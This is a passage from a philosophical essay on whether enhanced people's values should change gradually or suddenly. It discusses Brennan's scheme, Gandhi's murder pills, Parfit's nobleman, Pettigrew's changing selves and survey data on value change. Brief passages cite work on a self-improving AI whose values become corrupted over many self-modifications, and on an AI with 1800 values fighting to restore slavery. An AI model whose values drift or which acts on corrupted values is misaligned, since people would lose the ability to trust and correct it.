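| 2 | 120 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 144 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 5 | 207 | 249 | 20% | 149% |
| 10 | 516 | 619 | 20% | 519% |

Nobody in the table gains more than 20% in ability after the age of two, but the tenth generation ends up with more than six times the ability of the original population.

Ruth belongs to the first generation, so she could go no higher than 120, and both of her routes would be off limits. Spreading the alterations over a century wouldn't help, because she would be compared with her baseline, not with how she was the year before. The phrase "or later" in the second condition could be a loophole, since someone who measured her again after every step could take her to 619 in ten steps. That would defeat Brennan's purpose of keeping any individual from going through a radical change, but a guardian that adopted his scheme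 would have to rule it out explicitly.

Brennan chose the age of two because people on average have no memories from before age three, and because infants have only a rudimentary identity and can't yet value human achievements. A large change at that age therefore destroys very little, as with Benson-Tilsen's germline engineering. But the three conditions don't make the child likely to acquire her parents' values.

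Values could therefore change a great deal over generations without any individual losing theirs. Ruth's grandnieces might find amateur quartets a little slow. Their grandchildren might find all of today's music as simple as nursery rhymes, and might think it odd that anyone would spend half a life looking after a brother when a machine could do it. This needn't trouble Ruth if she only wants to keep her own attachments for as long as she lives. But Brennan's scheme doesn't assure her that there will always be people who care for one another as she cares for her brother.

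Brennan considers a version of this worry, that radically enhanced people would be unable to relate to their unenhanced ancestors. He first suggests that they might still admire us by making allowances, as "impressive for an unenhanced person". He then asks whether they would be more interested in us because we had lived recently, and imagines that our species had replaced *Homo erectus* only 300 to 500 years ago. We would probably be more curious about *Homo erectus* than we are now, but we would still look to our own species for our culture and philosophy. He gives up both replies and accepts the loss, because humanity would be pursuing its own improvement and each generation could choose to stop.

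Whether gradual enhancement would be an improvement depends on whose standards we use. By Agar's rule, people today should judge the plan by today's standards, but each later generation would judge it by standards that the earlier steps had helped to form. Their power to stop would help protect them against harms they can recognise, such as illness or cruelty, but it would do little to prevent the loss of something they have never valued.

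Still, Brennan's scheme largely answers Agar. Danaher had pointed out that children born posthuman would have no earlier self to lose, and Agar agreed, adding that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman. His remaining concern was that parents may not want children who see them as "contemptibly primitive". Brennan's scheme eases that concern because each generation is only one step ahead of its parents.

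### People who fall behind

The gap between living generations stays small only because the older ones die. If people stopped ageing, Ruth would still be alive, and still at 120, when the tenth generation reached 619. Agar fears that beings so far above ordinary people might claim a higher moral status and treat them as we treat animals. Brennan discusses the same problem for groups who refuse enhancement altogether, as the Amish refuse much modern technology. He replies, in part, that no technology is adopted with everybody's agreement, and that people would at least have a say at every stage, as they never did with the internet.

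Brennan would also let people who had fallen behind catch up in one leap, after a full assessment and proper consent. He compares this to voluntary euthanasia and says they could choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. The exception is fair to someone who can no longer take part in the society around them. But it would reopen the overnight route for Ruth, and falling behind would give her a strong new reason to take it. In a world without ageing, she would either fall steadily further behind or make the leap the scheme was designed to avoid.

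Brennan is stricter about society as a whole. He thinks people should stop if the only next step available were radical. He admits that repeated moderate steps might cross some unknown tipping point, but thinks that waiting a generation between steps would give scientists time to notice and keep society from becoming dependent on constant enhancement. To address the worry that even moderate changes can leave people feeling unlike themselves, as some patients report after deep brain stimulation, he recommends careful preparation and honest feedback from friends and family.

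All this assumes that people can tell a moderate step from a radical one. McBain complains that Agar never makes clear where moderate enhancement ends. Brennan compares the problem to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and offers four signs that an enhancement is probably radical: it gives people an ability no unenhanced human could have, it raises serious doubts about their moral status, it greatly changes what they are vulnerable to, or it leaves them and the unenhanced unable to relate to each other. He considers only the first necessary and none sufficient. For example, no unenhanced human could jump ten feet straight up, but being able to do so hardly seems radical.

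The last sign bears most directly on Ruth and her brother, and it is also the hardest to check in advance. Brennan allows that a few people might react radically to a moderate enhancement, as a few patients react badly to an ordinary drug. If too many did, he says, that would show that the enhancement was too close to radical, but a whole generation might already have had it by then.

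## The pacifist and the pills: small steps to a bad end

Brennan's scheme lets each generation decide whether to take another moderate step. A thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi shows how a series of such decisions can end badly even if everyone decides carefully and knows exactly what the next step will do.

In the simplest version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what it does, so he refuses. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* sets out his reasoning. Gandhi expects that if he took the pill, he would want to murder people and would do it, and more people would die. He judges this outcome by his current values, so it makes no difference that the later Gandhi would be pleased with it. The argument applies to other values too. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would have the same reason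 to refuse a change that made it stop caring about them.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the case to argue that an AI with good values would not need a separate conscience to restrain it, because it would want to keep those values. They added the condition that the AI must correctly predict how each alteration will affect it. Arbital likewise distinguishes wanting to keep one's values, as Ruth does, from having the skill to keep them, which she may lack.

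### A million dollars a pill

Scott Alexander (2012) changed the offer in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. His Gandhi would not take the murder pill for a million dollars, but is then offered the same sum to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would hardly be a danger to anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

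Suppose Gandhi decides at the start that he can safely go no lower than 95% of his original reluctance to murder, so he plans to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he has only 95% of that reluctance, and he minds a little less about losing more. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is up to five points more murderous than himself. The 95% Gandhi is then willing to go down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and so on, until after a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder.

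Before each pill, Gandhi compares himself with the man it would make him, and the difference is always small. The original Gandhi would be horrified by the total difference between himself and the killer, but he makes only the first few decisions. Later versions of him make the rest, and they care less and less about what he wanted to protect, while the payment stays the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a wider class of problems in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the whole series serves them badly. This can happen even if the person's values never change. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that causes pain and has a dial with a thousand settings. Each turn of the dial earns him money and adds too little pain to notice, so he always prefers one more turn. By the end he would gladly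 return all the money to be free of the pain. Something similar could happen to Ruth if every alteration made her a better chemist and left her slightly less at ease with her brother. She could still love him as much as ever and wish she had stopped earlier. Gandhi's case is worse because the man who has taken all the pills doesn't wish he had stopped.

### A fence set in advance

If Gandhi foresees this, he has a reason to refuse even the first pill, since taking it makes him more likely to take the rest. But refusing would lose his charity five million dollars that he thinks he could have earned safely. Alexander's solution is to set a limit beforehand. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

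Gandhi has to choose the limit carefully, because the 95% Gandhi will want to swear a new oath at 90%, and his argument for 90% will be as good as the original Gandhi's argument for 95%. Alexander therefore recommends a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out from the others.

His everyday example is a computer game that he wants to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, another ten minutes seems worth it, and the same is true at 12:10, and so on until sunrise. If he has decided on midnight in advance, he can see his choice as between stopping now and probably playing all night, since no later time stands out as a place to stop. Someone who doesn't think about stopping until 12:01 will find it harder to stick to a 12:10 limit, and might do better to stop at the end of the current turn.

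By this test 95% is a rather poor limit, because nothing distinguishes it from 94%. Taking no pills at all stands out much more, and so would a limit tied to something people can observe. For example, Ruth might decide to stop taking the pills for good if she ever misses two visits to her brother in a row without a reason. This could make her stop too soon, since the easiest limit to recognise may not be the best. But she and her friends could tell whether she had crossed this limit, and she would find it hard to argue later that a slightly different one would have done just as well.

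A penalty also works only if the later self still cares about what she would lose. Gandhi's arrangement with his friend depends on the pills weakening his pacifism but not his attachment to his possessions. If Ruth pledged her viola and then lost interest in music, the pledge would no longer deter her from breaking her promise. A guardian could enforce her limit whatever she came to want, but it would have to keep refusing her, and she might by then argue far better than she did when she asked for the limit.

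Alexander extends the idea to groups. He imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each followed by 1% of the population, where the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. If the Zoroastrians stand by while the government bans the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains, they will soon have too few allies left to prevent a ban on themselves. All the religions would do better to defend one another from the start. A public limit on enhancement could fail in the same way if every exception produced more enhanced people who no longer saw the point of the limit. But exceptions don't always have this effect. Alexander thinks some well-established exceptions to free speech, such as the one for shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, have become recognised boundaries themselves.

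### When small steps are safer

Gandhi's pills do exactly what he expects. Real alterations could also damage someone's values by accident. Whether small steps would reduce this danger depends on how the risk of a step varies with its size. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose transforming Ruth in a single jump has a 50% chance of corrupting one of her values, such as her love for her brother. Her doctors could divide the same transformation into fifty equal steps. If each step has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the value, the chance that at least one step corrupts it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

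If the risk of a step is proportional to its size, each of the fifty steps carries a fiftieth of the original risk, or 1%, and the total is about 40%. If the risk is proportional to the square of the size, each step carries only 0.02%, and the total is about 1%. But perhaps every operation carries at least a 2% risk, however little it changes, because opening the skull is dangerous. The total would then be about 64%, which is worse than the single jump. The table extends the comparison to other numbers of steps.

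| Number of steps | Risk proportional to step size | Risk proportional to the square of step size | Risk proportional to step size, but at least 2% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.05% | almost 100% |

When risk is proportional to size, dividing the change into smaller steps achieves very little. Even the drop in the chance of corruption from 50% to 40% is less of an improvement than it seems, because both routes produce half a corruption per person on average. On the slow route a few people suffer two or more, which leaves slightly more people with none. Small steps are much safer only if halving a step's size cuts its risk by more than half. That might be true if a brain can fully absorb a slight disturbance but not a large one, and it might be true only for some kinds of alteration.

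The problem becomes severe when there are many steps. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI improving itself might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 63%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a risk per change of about one in a hundred million.

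The steps may not be independent, though. If accidents come mostly from some flaw in the method, a long run of successful steps is evidence that the method is sound. The doctors might also learn as they go. If the first step carried a 1% risk and each later step a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total would stay below about 1.1% however many steps Ruth took. To learn, the doctors need enough time between steps to find out what the last one did.

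### Catching errors between steps

Suppose an examiner checks Ruth after every step, finds any corruption with probability *d*, and repairs it before the next step. The chance that a step leaves lasting damage falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). If the examiner catches 90% of errors, the total risk over fifty steps falls from 40% to about 5% when each step's risk is proportional to its size, and from 64% to about 10% when every step carries a 2% risk.

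The same examination after a single jump would also reduce the risk from 50% to 5%, so checking is a reason to go slowly only if it works better on the slow route. It may well work better there, because after a jump that has gone wrong, Ruth might refuse to let anyone repair her, or the doctors might not know which of a thousand simultaneous changes to reverse. If the doctors could repair nothing after a jump, the risk would be 50% on the fast route and 5% on the slow one.

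But small errors may be harder to see. Yudkowsky warned that people might not notice their goals shifting a little at a time. If examiners caught 90% of errors after a jump but only half after a small step, the jump would leave a 5% risk and the fifty proportional steps together would leave about 22%.

The examiners' choice of whom to compare Ruth with also matters. If they had compared each Gandhi with the previous one, they would have found a change of only one point and no sign of an accident. A rule that allowed a difference of up to five points would then have permitted all hundred pills, but it would have stopped him at the sixth if they had compared him with the original Gandhi.

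### Speed, distance and a record of the earlier self

A speed limit would therefore do little to help a guardian stop Gandhi from becoming a killer. If the guardian allowed him one pill a year, he would lose all his pacifism in a century. A limit on distance, such as five points from where he started, would let him take five pills in one evening but never a sixth. To enforce it, the guardian would need a record of what he was like at the start and regular comparisons with it. These comparisons would be useful even without a fixed limit, because they would show Gandhi and his friends how far he had moved.

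Ruth's record might include her account of what her brother means to her and her answers to several hundred imaginary dilemmas. Someone other than Ruth should probably make the comparison, because Agar expects enhanced people to find much of their own past trivial.

Another advantage of a distance limit is that nobody has to say which step was wrong. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a series of changes that each look like moral improvement, starting with a wish to be more altruistic. Later versions of Armstrong care about all sentient creatures, then about all living things, because sentience has no sharp boundary, and eventually about everything. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary conversation in which he shows the series to a young AI as an example of extrapolation going wrong. The AI asks him to identify the "first forbidden transition" and to state a general rule against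 it.

Other readers found this hard to do. One thought the first step was wrong, because "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last step, since the earlier ones at least had reasons. In a third reader's continuation of the conversation, the human asks the AI to make him a little smarter so that he can answer, and the AI asks him for a rule for telling which upgrades are safe. A guardian with a distance limit could stop the series without resolving any of this, as long as it could tell that the latest Armstrong was too far from the original.

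One reader wanted to keep the original Armstrong and have each new version win his approval before going further. Another proposed simulating an argument between the original and the final version, and accepting the final values only if the original was convinced. A critic asked how the AI would distinguish being convinced from being hypnotised or manipulated. This is a serious difficulty, because a greatly enhanced Ruth might be able to talk her forty-year-old self into almost anything. Keeping only a record of her earlier self would avoid this problem, but a record can't recognise a good argument.

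### Moral progress

Limits on how far people's values can change also prevent moral improvement. Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. A guardian that held a slaveholder close to his starting values would have protected his belief that he could own people. One of Armstrong's readers imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because he thinks women would get rights next. The man's prediction is right, but he is wrong to think that outcome would be bad. Another reader, like Bostrom, made a comparison with children who don't want to grow up.

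The objection is much stronger against a universal limit than against one that Ruth chooses for herself. Her love for her brother harms nobody, and she can protect it while leaving her political opinions free to change. But a guardian could not let everyone protect whatever values they chose, because the slaveholder would protect his belief in slavery.

The objection also doesn't show that people's values should be free to move in any direction, since Yudkowsky and colleagues expect most random changes to be worse than none. A guardian could try to allow only the changes that come from learning facts or hearing better arguments, but it would then have to judge each change, which a simple distance limit doesn't require.

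One reader of Armstrong's post suggested, as a compromise, that the AI extrapolate at most two or three steps beyond a person's present values. The person could later raise or lower that number if their extrapolated self approved. The reader hoped this would prevent anything horrifying without fixing people's values forever. Under this rule, the slaveholder could have moved some way towards abolition and then further. But the 95% Gandhi could use the same rule to move his limit to 90%, and whether the guardian should let him depends on whether his judgment or the original Gandhi's counts for more.

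## The Russian nobleman: which self's values should count

Long before the thought experiment about Gandhi and the pill, Parfit described a man who tried to bind his later self. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

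Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, unless something clouds the recipient's judgement. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore his later begging because he is addicted. But the nobleman is in his right mind. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares him to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and in a sense he no longer exists.

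A guardian that held Ruth at ninety to what she wanted at forty would, like the wife, be assuming that the earlier self has some authority over the later one. This may be easy to accept in Parfit's story only because most readers approve of giving land to peasants. Suppose instead that a young reactionary signs a document to keep the estates in his family, and makes his wife promise to refuse if he ever asks to revoke it. Twenty years later he knows the peasants well, is ashamed of how they live and wants to give them the land. Few people would admire his wife for refusing. If coming first gave the socialist authority over his later self, it would give the reactionary the same authority.

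Parfit's account also limits what the young man can demand. The weaker the connections between two selves, the less the earlier one's commitments bind the later one, and Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Similarly, he argues that a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may not deserve punishment now. By the same reasoning, the middle-aged nobleman may owe the young socialist very little. The scheme works because the young man has tied up the land and obtained his wife's promise.

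Parfit says that talk of earlier and later selves suits only sharp breaks, as when a pleasure-seeking Italian youth became St Francis. If the nobleman's socialism faded slightly every year, his wife could not name a date on which the young man ceased to exist. Her reason for refusing would be hardest to state after a slow change, the kind a speed limit would produce.

### If the present self decides

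Parfit argues that people should act on the ideals they hold now. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If these were mere preferences, he might prudently avoid anything that would embarrass him in middle age, such as signing petitions. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as the values he believes in. This supports Agar's rule that people facing a transformative change should go by their current attitudes.

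But everyone has a present self at every age. At twenty-five the nobleman should act on his socialism, and at fifty he should act on what he believes then, which may include trying to get his land back. Parfit accepts that reasons of this kind do not extend over time. To hold Ruth to the values she had at forty, the guardian would have to explain what is special about that age. It could say that this was the last time she judged the matter with a mind nobody had altered. That is a good reason to record her values, but enforcing them would also preserve her mistakes, as it would with the reactionary.

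The argument also applies only to values that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. From age seven to twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. Ruth could lose interest in her brother in the same way. People who change their minds usually have a reason that others can examine, but Ruth might have none.

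### If the later self decides

An older self has usually seen more of life, so it may seem arrogant to assume that one's present values are right. Parfit considers someone who believes she is always growing wiser. If she can predict a change of mind and trusts it, she has in effect already changed her mind. Deferring to her later self therefore matters only when she can't predict what it will think, and then she must trust it blindly. That trust may be misplaced. Parfit observes that many poets make worse selections of their own work with each new edition.

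The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a clearer reason for doubt in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Deborah knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. This is plainly a bad reason not to wait, since her gladness would come from a bond that she would form just as strongly with the other child.

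A self altered to approve of a change will approve of it, whatever the change was. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a milder version of this problem. One proposed test for whether a government may steer people's choices is whether those people would themselves judge the policy acceptable. If the policy changes their values, they may judge it acceptable only because of that change.

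Later regret can mislead people too. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would improve her literary taste so much that she would think the book poor and regret writing it.

### If both selves count

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value each self would place on the resulting life by that self's weight, then adds up the results. The weights sum to one. When the outcome is uncertain, she uses her present beliefs about what is likely.

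Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2 and a conservation career at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate her life at 18, whereas conservation would stay at 6. If her later self has weight *w*, the police career scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*.

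| Weight of Aneri's later self | Police career | Conservation career |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6 |
| 25% | 6 | 6 |
| 33% | 7.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 |

She should join the police only if her later self gets more than a quarter of the total weight. If her past, present and future selves counted equally, she should join, even though she doesn't admire the life she would lead. In what Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection, equal weights can reward people for adapting their values to a bad situation they could have improved. By this measure, someone in an oppressive society might do better to learn to like oppression than to fight it.

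His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from one's present values. Suppose the young nobleman rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self rates them the other way round. If the young man has a weight of 70% and his older self 30%, giving the land away wins by 7 to 3. If the older self became so greedy that he rated keeping the land at 30, keeping it would win by 9 to 7 simply because he wanted it more. But his values would then be further from the young man's, so his weight should fall. If it fell to 10%, giving the land away would win by 9 to 3.

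The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports two objections to Pettigrew's method from the philosopher L. A. Paul. The method treats our future selves like other people whose interests we must balance, but they are supposed to be us. It also requires a common scale, and it is hard to know whether 6 means the same to Aneri before and after she changes. This problem would be much worse for Ruth, whose enhanced self might feel everything more intensely.

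The method somewhat favours the slow route for Ruth. Today she would give most weight to selves who resemble her, and the slow route includes decades of them. But in thirty years she will have changed, and she will centre the weights on the values she holds then. Pettigrew thinks she may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited her, and he argues that changing weights are not irrational. Changing weights would still let her move away from her brother a little at a time, much as Gandhi took his pills, unless she had set a limit in advance.

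### How the change came about

Asking how one self turned into the other may be more useful than asking which is in charge. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values can change gradually or abruptly, and from causes inside or outside the person. Speed is only one feature of the change.

Another consideration is how much the person could have known. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first effect with her example of durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. Until you taste it, you don't know what it is like or how much you will value it. Paul thinks becoming a parent has both effects. A childless person can't work out the expected value of having a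 child in the usual way, because they don't know what value to assign to the experience, and their preferences may change once they become a parent.

Several philosophers think people can know enough to choose. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that we can often estimate the value of an experience we have never had. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, you have good reason to look, even if nobody can describe what is inside. Others point out that someone who has helped bring up a much younger sibling knows a fair amount about parenthood. Paul replies that people who rely on others' ratings aren't choosing based on what the life would be like for themselves.

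A small first alteration might give Ruth some experience to extrapolate from, as babysitting does for a future parent. This advantage of small steps is real but limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that love often transforms people through steps that seem trivial, such as a smile, then a coffee, then a dinner. Decades later they realise they could never have imagined the life they now have.

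The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied such changes before Paul. According to Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), she distinguished decisions by size. We "pick" when the options are identical, as with boxes of corn flakes, and "choose" when we weigh costs and benefits, as with the week's groceries. We "opt" when we make a big decision, one that alters the beliefs and desires we would use to weigh it. She thought nobody can opt rationally in the ordinary sense, though they might still opt reasonably.

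Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* contrasts this with converting and drifting. A convert's outlook changes suddenly. A drifter makes a series of modest choices and discovers only afterwards that they added up to a big one. Drifting is a serious problem for a speed limit. If the guardian offered Ruth the overnight change, she would at least know that she was making the most important decision of her life. Over a hundred years, she might make several thousand medium-sized decisions and never face the big one. To prevent this, the guardian would have to stop her from time to time and make her consider the whole change.

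### Does aspiration need time?

People can also change gradually without drifting. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they do not yet fully grasp, for example by trying to acquire a passion for music. They act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which they know are defective versions of the reasons they hope to have later. Ruth might study a late quartet that bores her partly to please the other players and partly because she suspects she is missing something. If she succeeds, she will play it for its own sake, and her original reasons will seem inadequate.

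Callard thinks becoming a parent is a gradual process, rather than something that follows automatically from a single decision. In her account, as described in Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, people imagine having children, spend time with children and try to learn what parenthood involves. This can go in fits and starts, and a couple's decision to go ahead is one part of it. The account lets us connect the two selves without giving either authority over the other, since the earlier self starts the process and the later self can understand its purpose.

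Most of this depends on effort and understanding, which a faster mind could supply sooner. If Ruth's mind ran a thousand times as fast, she could do ten years of solitary study in under four days. She would still have listened, made mistakes and corrected them. An operation that installed a love of late quartets would be different, however long it took, because she would have learned nothing.

Some learning can't speed up with the learner, though. Ruth has to rehearse with three other people, who would still need forty minutes to play a forty-minute quartet. Someone learning to be a good parent has to wait for the child to grow. If Ruth's mind sped up, she might acquire values that need only books and thought much sooner than values that need other people. This is a better argument for pacing her than a general claim that wisdom takes time, but it applies only while the people around her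 remain slow.

Aspiration doesn't ensure a good result either. The nobleman might work hard to become a polished aristocrat and practise looking down on his tenants until it feels natural. The young socialist would still have been right to dread becoming that person, even though he brought about the change himself.

### Telling growth from drift

A change counts as growth only if the person approves of it on reflection, both before and after. Either approval can mislead, so it also helps to ask how the person came to approve. The table applies four questions to three familiar or imaginable changes.

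| Question | Religious conversion | Recovery from addiction | Implant that makes its owner content with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would they have agreed beforehand, given an accurate description? | Often not | Usually, at least between cravings | Probably not |
| Can they now give reasons that their earlier self could follow? | Sometimes | Yes | Only that they feel content |
| Could they have ended up disapproving of the change? | Yes, if they are free to doubt | Yes | No |
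| Do they still approve during a break from whatever changed them? | It varies | Usually, even if they relapse | Probably not |

Conversion is the hardest case. In the New Testament, Saul persecutes Christians until a vision on the road to Damascus turns him into the Apostle Paul. The day before, Saul would have been appalled to learn what he would become, so the change fails the first question. Paul would answer that he had learned the truth, and that Saul would have agreed if he had known it. Believers and unbelievers dispute whether it was the truth, and no test of this kind can settle that. The other questions can still distinguish a convert who discusses their doubts and keeps their faith during a year abroad from one whose new friends punish any expression of doubt, even if the second convert took five years to join.

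Recovery from addiction does well on every question. Parfit listed a nicotine addiction among the things he would be glad to lose, and many smokers would agree even while craving a cigarette. When someone with an addiction insists that they don't want to recover, we have to ask whether they say the same when they aren't craving the drug, since the craving may be distorting their answer. Recovery would count as growth even if a pill ended the addiction overnight, because working towards a new value matters most when people can't yet say clearly what they want, and someone who wants to stop smoking can.

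The implant fails mainly because it produces the approval that is supposed to justify it. Its owner could approve sincerely and would probably refuse to switch it off, so a guardian should settle the terms of a trial period without it before anyone installs it. An implant that relieved severe depression might pass if the patient had asked for it and could still come to dislike it. But if a device made Ruth slightly more content with the device each year, the slow pace would not make Ruth's approval a better justification for it.

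## How human values change: ordinary lives and deep brain stimulation

People's values change without any device, so a guardian limiting how fast Ruth changed would need to know how much she would have changed anyway. Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include benevolence (caring for the people close to you), security, achievement and self-direction. People rate how important each value is to them, and some studies ask the same people again years later.

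### The natural rate

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each of nine values, they checked whether the people who cared about it most in 2008 still cared about it most in 2020. The average correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place in the ranking and 0 would mean that the 2008 ranking did not help predict the 2020 one.

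They also looked at how each person ranked the nine values against one another. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.61. A quarter of people had a correlation of about 0.84 or more, so their priorities had hardly changed. Another quarter had a correlation of 0.47 or less, and a few people had almost reversed their priorities. The youngest generation's rankings changed most.

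| Generation, oldest first | Similarity of a person's own two rankings | Stability of people's places within their generation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.44 probably understates how stable values are, because people answer questionnaires a little differently each time even if they haven't changed. Between 2008 and 2009 the correlation was only 0.53, and it is hard to believe that so many people changed their values in a year. If that whole first drop was noise, the real stability over the next eleven years would be about 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83. If values kept moving at that rate, the figure would fall to about 0.18 after a century. Nobody has tracked anyone's values for that long, and the estimate is probably too low, since people seem to change less as they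 get older. But it suggests that a hundred years of ordinary life might take Ruth a long way from her present priorities without a single alteration.

Some of the change in people's values follows a common direction. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German surveys, one of 242 peace activists over 18 years and one of the general population over 26 years. They found that all values kept changing up to age 40. People came to care more about others' welfare and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. The shifts were small. Among the activists, the average importance of the values that include helpfulness rose from 6.19 to 6.41 on a scale from 0 to 8. A little over 40% of the variation in the activists' answers came from the same people answering differently at different times, but steady trends accounted for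 only about 3% to 5% of it. The rest was noise and ups and downs.

This is limited evidence for a rule about everyone. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only the Dutch and German studies have followed adults' values over a substantial period of their lives.

In a shorter study, *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. They found that the values people considered most important tended to be the most stable, a pattern that personality traits did not show. If Ruth's love for her brother is among the things she values most, ordinary ageing may be less likely to weaken it than to change her opinion of late quartets. However, none of these questionnaires measures attachment to a particular person. Ruth could give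 benevolence the same high score at forty and at sixty even if she had stopped visiting her brother and begun helping someone else instead.

### Migration, parenthood and war

Big events can change values much faster than ageing does, though the effect often fades. *The New State That We Are Building*, a study of authoritarian attitudes, cites two projects that tracked people's values as they migrated. Both found changes, but in the one that checked again two years later, the migrants' values had returned to what they were before the move.

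War and terrorism have had similar effects. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, young Israelis gave more weight to tradition, power and security during the 2006 war with Lebanon, and less to benevolence and self-direction. Finnish adolescents cared more about security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon returned to normal. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports three surveys of different groups in Ukraine, 1,479 people in all, which suggest that attachment to the country and to democracy rose when the full-scale war began and fell as it continued. The quickest reversal came in the pandemic. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a Polish study in which security and caring for others became more important two weeks into the first lockdown, but the increase had shrunk after four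 weeks. Other changes, such as a greater concern for nature, were still present at that point.

Parenthood is different because the new circumstances last. The psychologists Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Sointu Leikas and Markku Verkasalo reported in 2018 that new mothers came to care more about conservation values, which include security and tradition. In British survey data, women's views on the roles of men and women became more traditional on average after a first child, while men's did not. Among people who started out progressive, however, both women and men became more traditional.

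So a fast change in values can be temporary, and if Ruth's priorities changed suddenly after an upheaval in her life, a guardian might do best to wait. But it would be risky to expect her old priorities to return after an alteration to her brain. The migrants presumably drifted back because they were the same people getting used to a new place. If an operation had changed whatever made Ruth care about her brother, there might be nothing left to make her care about him again.

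### Do people see it coming?

Ruth probably expects to change less than she will. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. About four-fifths were women, and most came from the website of a French television programme about happiness. The researchers asked some people to fill in a questionnaire as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared, for example, the change thirty-year-olds predicted with the change forty-year-olds remembered.

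At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. This was true of personality (7,519 people), of values (2,717) and of preferences such as favourite food, favourite music and best friend (7,130). The gap was largest for values. It was smaller among older people, but even those over fifty showed it. In an experiment with 170 people, one group named their current favourite band and another named their favourite band of ten years ago. On average, the first group would pay $129 to see their band in ten years, and the second would pay $80 to see theirs next week.

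People might exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues looked at 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The correlation between their two results was 0.52. In the French sample, the correlation between present and remembered personality was almost the same, at 0.51, but the correlation between present and predicted personality was 0.65. People seemed to remember roughly how much they had changed, but to underestimate how much they would change in the future.

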